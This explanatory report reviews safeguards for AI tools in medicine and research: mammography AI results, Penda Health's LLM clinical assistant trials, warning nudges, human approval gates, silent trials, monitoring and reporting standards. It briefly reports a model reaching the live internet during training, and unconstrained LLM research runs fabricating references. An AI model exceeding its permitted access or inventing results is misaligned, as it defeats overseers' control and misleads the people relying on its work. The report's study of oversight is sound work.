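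The early results could not show whether AI-supported screening missed dangerous cancers, because missed cancers are found only later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

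| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 1.18 only just met that condition. The result is good evidence that the AI did not make screening much worse, but it does not show that the AI prevented interval cancers.

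The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers found would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some that would never have done harm. Such overtreatment is less of a concern here because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue.

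Radiologists in MASAI worked with the AI's normal error rate, rather than the many deliberately wrong suggestions used in experiments on overtrust. Any harm from overtrust was too small to make the overall results clearly worse.

### An LLM assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician writes it. A green mark means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow mark means it has advice the clinician may open. A red mark brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before choosing whether to change the decision.

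*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tested and supervised the tool. Its quality team first audited an early version on 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. With a sample that small, the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as about 3%. Staff then tested the next version before launch and made its red warnings less frequent, because the tool was asking for more medical history than the clinics could realistically record.

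Some problems appeared only in live use. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful. Penda found this by watching clinicians work, and its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Penda also ran the tool in the background for clinicians without access to it. This let managers compare how often visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings, so they were often ignoring them. Penda then coached these clinicians and told each one how they ranked against colleagues, and their rate fell substantially.

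Penda gave the AI tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated 5,666 of almost 40,000 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But they judged only the written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it is. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

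A later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

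Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The notes were again better with AI, and experts more often judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

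The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases. Ignoring good advice was probably a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

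Coaching clinicians to resolve red warnings could therefore help, but a clinician can resolve a warning by following wrong advice. A clinic that rewards a low rate of unresolved warnings may encourage overtrust, so it would also need to check whether the advice was right.

An outside safety board monitored the trial and could recommend stopping it. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. The trial could still have missed rare harms, because detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

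### A coloured warning next to the advice

After a 20-hour course failed to make doctors immune to wrong advice, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warning them as they read it. In this trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three cases. Half the physicians saw only the advice, while the others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the second group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

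According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the average determines the signal's colour. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above this but below 100%, and green if all three are 100% confident.

In a hypothetical example, ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% average 70%, so the signal is red. Ratings of 100%, 80% and 80% average about 87%, so the signal is orange, even though two of the three ratings are below 85%. GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and is one of the raters, so a high rating of its own answer can mask lower ratings from the other models.

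The signal also fails when all three models make the same mistake. Suppose each model overlooks 20% of wrong advice. If their failures are unrelated, all three overlook the same wrong advice in 0.8% of cases:

0.20³ = 0.008

But if half of what each model misses comes from an outdated guideline that all three learned, at least 10% of wrong advice will get past all three. Adding a fourth model with the same training would not help. A doctor who saw a reassuring colour in such a case might trust the wrong advice more than they would have without a signal.

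The trial probably made the signal look better than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes. It may well repeat a mistake of its own when it rates the advice. The physicians also saw only six signals. On a busy ward, doctors might start to ignore them, as they do other frequent alerts.

The two warnings appeared together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 7.6-point gain. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases rose by about 15 points. In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points across all six cases, so the warnings may have prevented roughly half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials involved different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

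### Fixed code and human decisions in research

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a safeguard for AI-assisted social science. In its system, LLMs propose questions, criticise methods and draft papers, but fixed code prepares the data and calculates the results. A person must approve the research question before work continues, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication.

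The comparison was the same LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without these constraints. It wrote its own code for the data and the calculations, and went from one stage to the next without approval. The main experiment had 100 runs of each version on four datasets, including UK Biobank's medical data and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts looked for critical failures, such as an impossible research question or a conclusion that the results did not support. They found such failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones.

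In calculating the 16% failure rate, the researchers counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed study for publication, because the system had contained the flaw. That is reasonable for a safeguard meant to keep bad research from being published, but it is a weaker measure of how much good research the system produces. The method for establishing cause and effect was not credible in 35 of the 100 constrained runs, so at least 19 runs had this fault but did not count as failures.

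One of the refused studies examined whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme reduced inflammation. It compared rural with urban residents, which works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. A fixed statistical test showed that their trends had differed before the scheme began. The LLM reviews at first understated this problem, and the person eventually rejected the study.

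The researchers ran 80 more studies on two of the datasets as an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Without fixed code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Despite the paper's title, removing the fixed code increased failures more than removing the human decisions did. Each condition had only 20 runs, so chance could explain the effect of removing either one alone, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 4 failures to 14 when both were removed. It is also unclear why fixed code helped so much, because data-processing errors were the main fault in only one run of each version in the main experiment. Invented references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs and 3 constrained ones.

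Zhu and colleagues tested their own system and used only one LLM. The experts were not supposed to know which version had produced a study, but a record that ended with a person's refusal would have revealed it. The researchers did not measure how long people spent on each decision, what they looked at or whether other people would have made the same decisions. The experiment supports placing human decisions at these points, but hospitals and laboratories cannot assume that a hurried reviewer would do as well. Later audits would still need the logs and code, which improve the detection of faults in papers by AI agents.

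### Running a model silently before launch

Shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, is the most direct safeguard against deploying a model without local validation. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) explains that the team can use the trial to choose alert thresholds and test whether the system fits into the workflow, as well as to measure the model's accuracy.

The process below combines the procedure at Duke's health innovation institute, described in *Accelerating health system innovation*, with practice at other hospitals.

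1. Clinicians and developers agree on what the model should improve and how many alerts staff can handle per shift.
2. Developers test the model on the hospital's past patients.
3. Engineers connect it to live records, and the system stores its predictions where clinicians cannot see them.
4. Once the patients' outcomes are known, the team compares them with the predictions and checks which inputs were missing or late.
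5. The team corrects any faults and repeats the test on new patients.
6. The hospital uses the silent results to decide whether to launch the model.

The clearest example is a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. According to *The silent trial*, the model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, or chance, on new patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent tests.

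Other silent trials found smaller drops. *DEPLOYR* reports that the AUROCs of 12 models for laboratory tests were generally several percentage points lower than on past data, partly because some information in the hospital's archive was not available when the live system had to make a prediction. In *From prediction to practice*, the AUROC of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61.

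A silent trial can also reveal that a condition is rarer than expected. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, the patient deteriorated within 96 hours in 20.3% of cases in the original test set but only 10.1% in the silent trial. The PPV of a hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and specificity in both would fall from about 50% to 31%.

These examples are strong evidence that silent trials find faults. None compared patients at hospitals with and without a silent trial, so the benefit to patients is unmeasured. A silent trial also cannot reveal overtrust or ignored alerts, because nobody acts on the output.

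A silent trial takes longer when the condition is rarer. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 patients with the condition. In the sepsis study at the University of Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, so finding 92 cases would take about 2,250 encounters. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, it would take about 92,000 patients. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital needed six months to collect 1,052 admissions.

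Hospitals also have no standard procedure for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines, and the 75 studies it covered, published between 2015 and 2025, varied widely in their terms and methods. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project, CANAIRI, that is developing guidelines.

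### Monitoring after launch

Patients and procedures keep changing after a silent trial ends. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of the appointments used to train the MRI model, 5% of those in its silent trial and nearly 10% by the end of the period when the hospital acted on its predictions. A model that passes its silent trial can therefore become less accurate later.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends tracking error rates, system errors and how often people approve the output, and considering a new validation whenever the model or its instructions change. This is sensible, but some of these numbers are hard to interpret. For example, if doctors' approval rate rises from 95% to 99%, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

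Monitoring has led to changes in practice. Penda used it to discover the slow responses and the ignored warnings, and the team running its second trial quickly found and fixed an error that had given some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. OpenAI also used monitoring to catch a model that had reached the live internet during training. But the organisations involved reported these successes themselves, and their reports do not show whether monitoring improves patients' outcomes.

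### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report about a medical prediction model, such as where the data came from and how they tested the model. REFORMS is a similar checklist for science that uses machine learning, and includes questions about data leakage. Both can make it easier to see what a paper has left out, but neither has been shown to reduce false results or improve patient care.

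A checklist cannot catch a mistake that researchers do not know they made, such as filling in missing values using the training and test data together. Journals could test whether a checklist helps by requiring it for a random half of submissions and having independent researchers rerun the analyses in both halves.

Good reporting at least makes later checks possible. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, the reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, and reported the LLM's version, settings and full instructions. Another clinic could use these details to test whether a newer version gives better or worse advice.

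### Who pays?

The people who pay for a safeguard are often not the ones who sell the tool.

| Safeguard | Main costs | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial in ordinary care | Following thousands of patients, and about three years between the last enrolment and the final results in MASAI | Governments, charities or the tool's maker |
| Coloured warning | Three extra LLM ratings for each piece of advice, and doctors' time | The maker or the hospital |
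| Fixed code and human decisions in research | Writing the code, and experts' time for three decisions per study | The research group |
| Silent trial | Engineers' and clinicians' time, and a delay of months | The hospital |
| Monitoring after launch | Repeated checks by skilled staff | The hospital, the maker or both |
| Reporting standards | Authors' and reviewers' time | Researchers and journals |

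Running the LLM is often the cheapest part. In the second Kenyan trial, it cost about $0.04 per patient, less than the $0.15 per patient that the clinics saved on antibiotics, but the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and supervising the tool. In the social-science experiment, using the LLM cost $0.80 to $1.50 per study, and the researchers gave no figure for the time people spent on decisions.

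Checking an AI tool's outputs takes a lot of skilled staff time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the tool's error rate from 1% to 2%, a hospital would need to check about 2,300 outputs before the change and another 2,300 after it. At two minutes per output, each sample would take about 77 hours. A hospital can reduce this work by checking only the outputs that could do serious harm, or by sharing results with other hospitals that use the same version.
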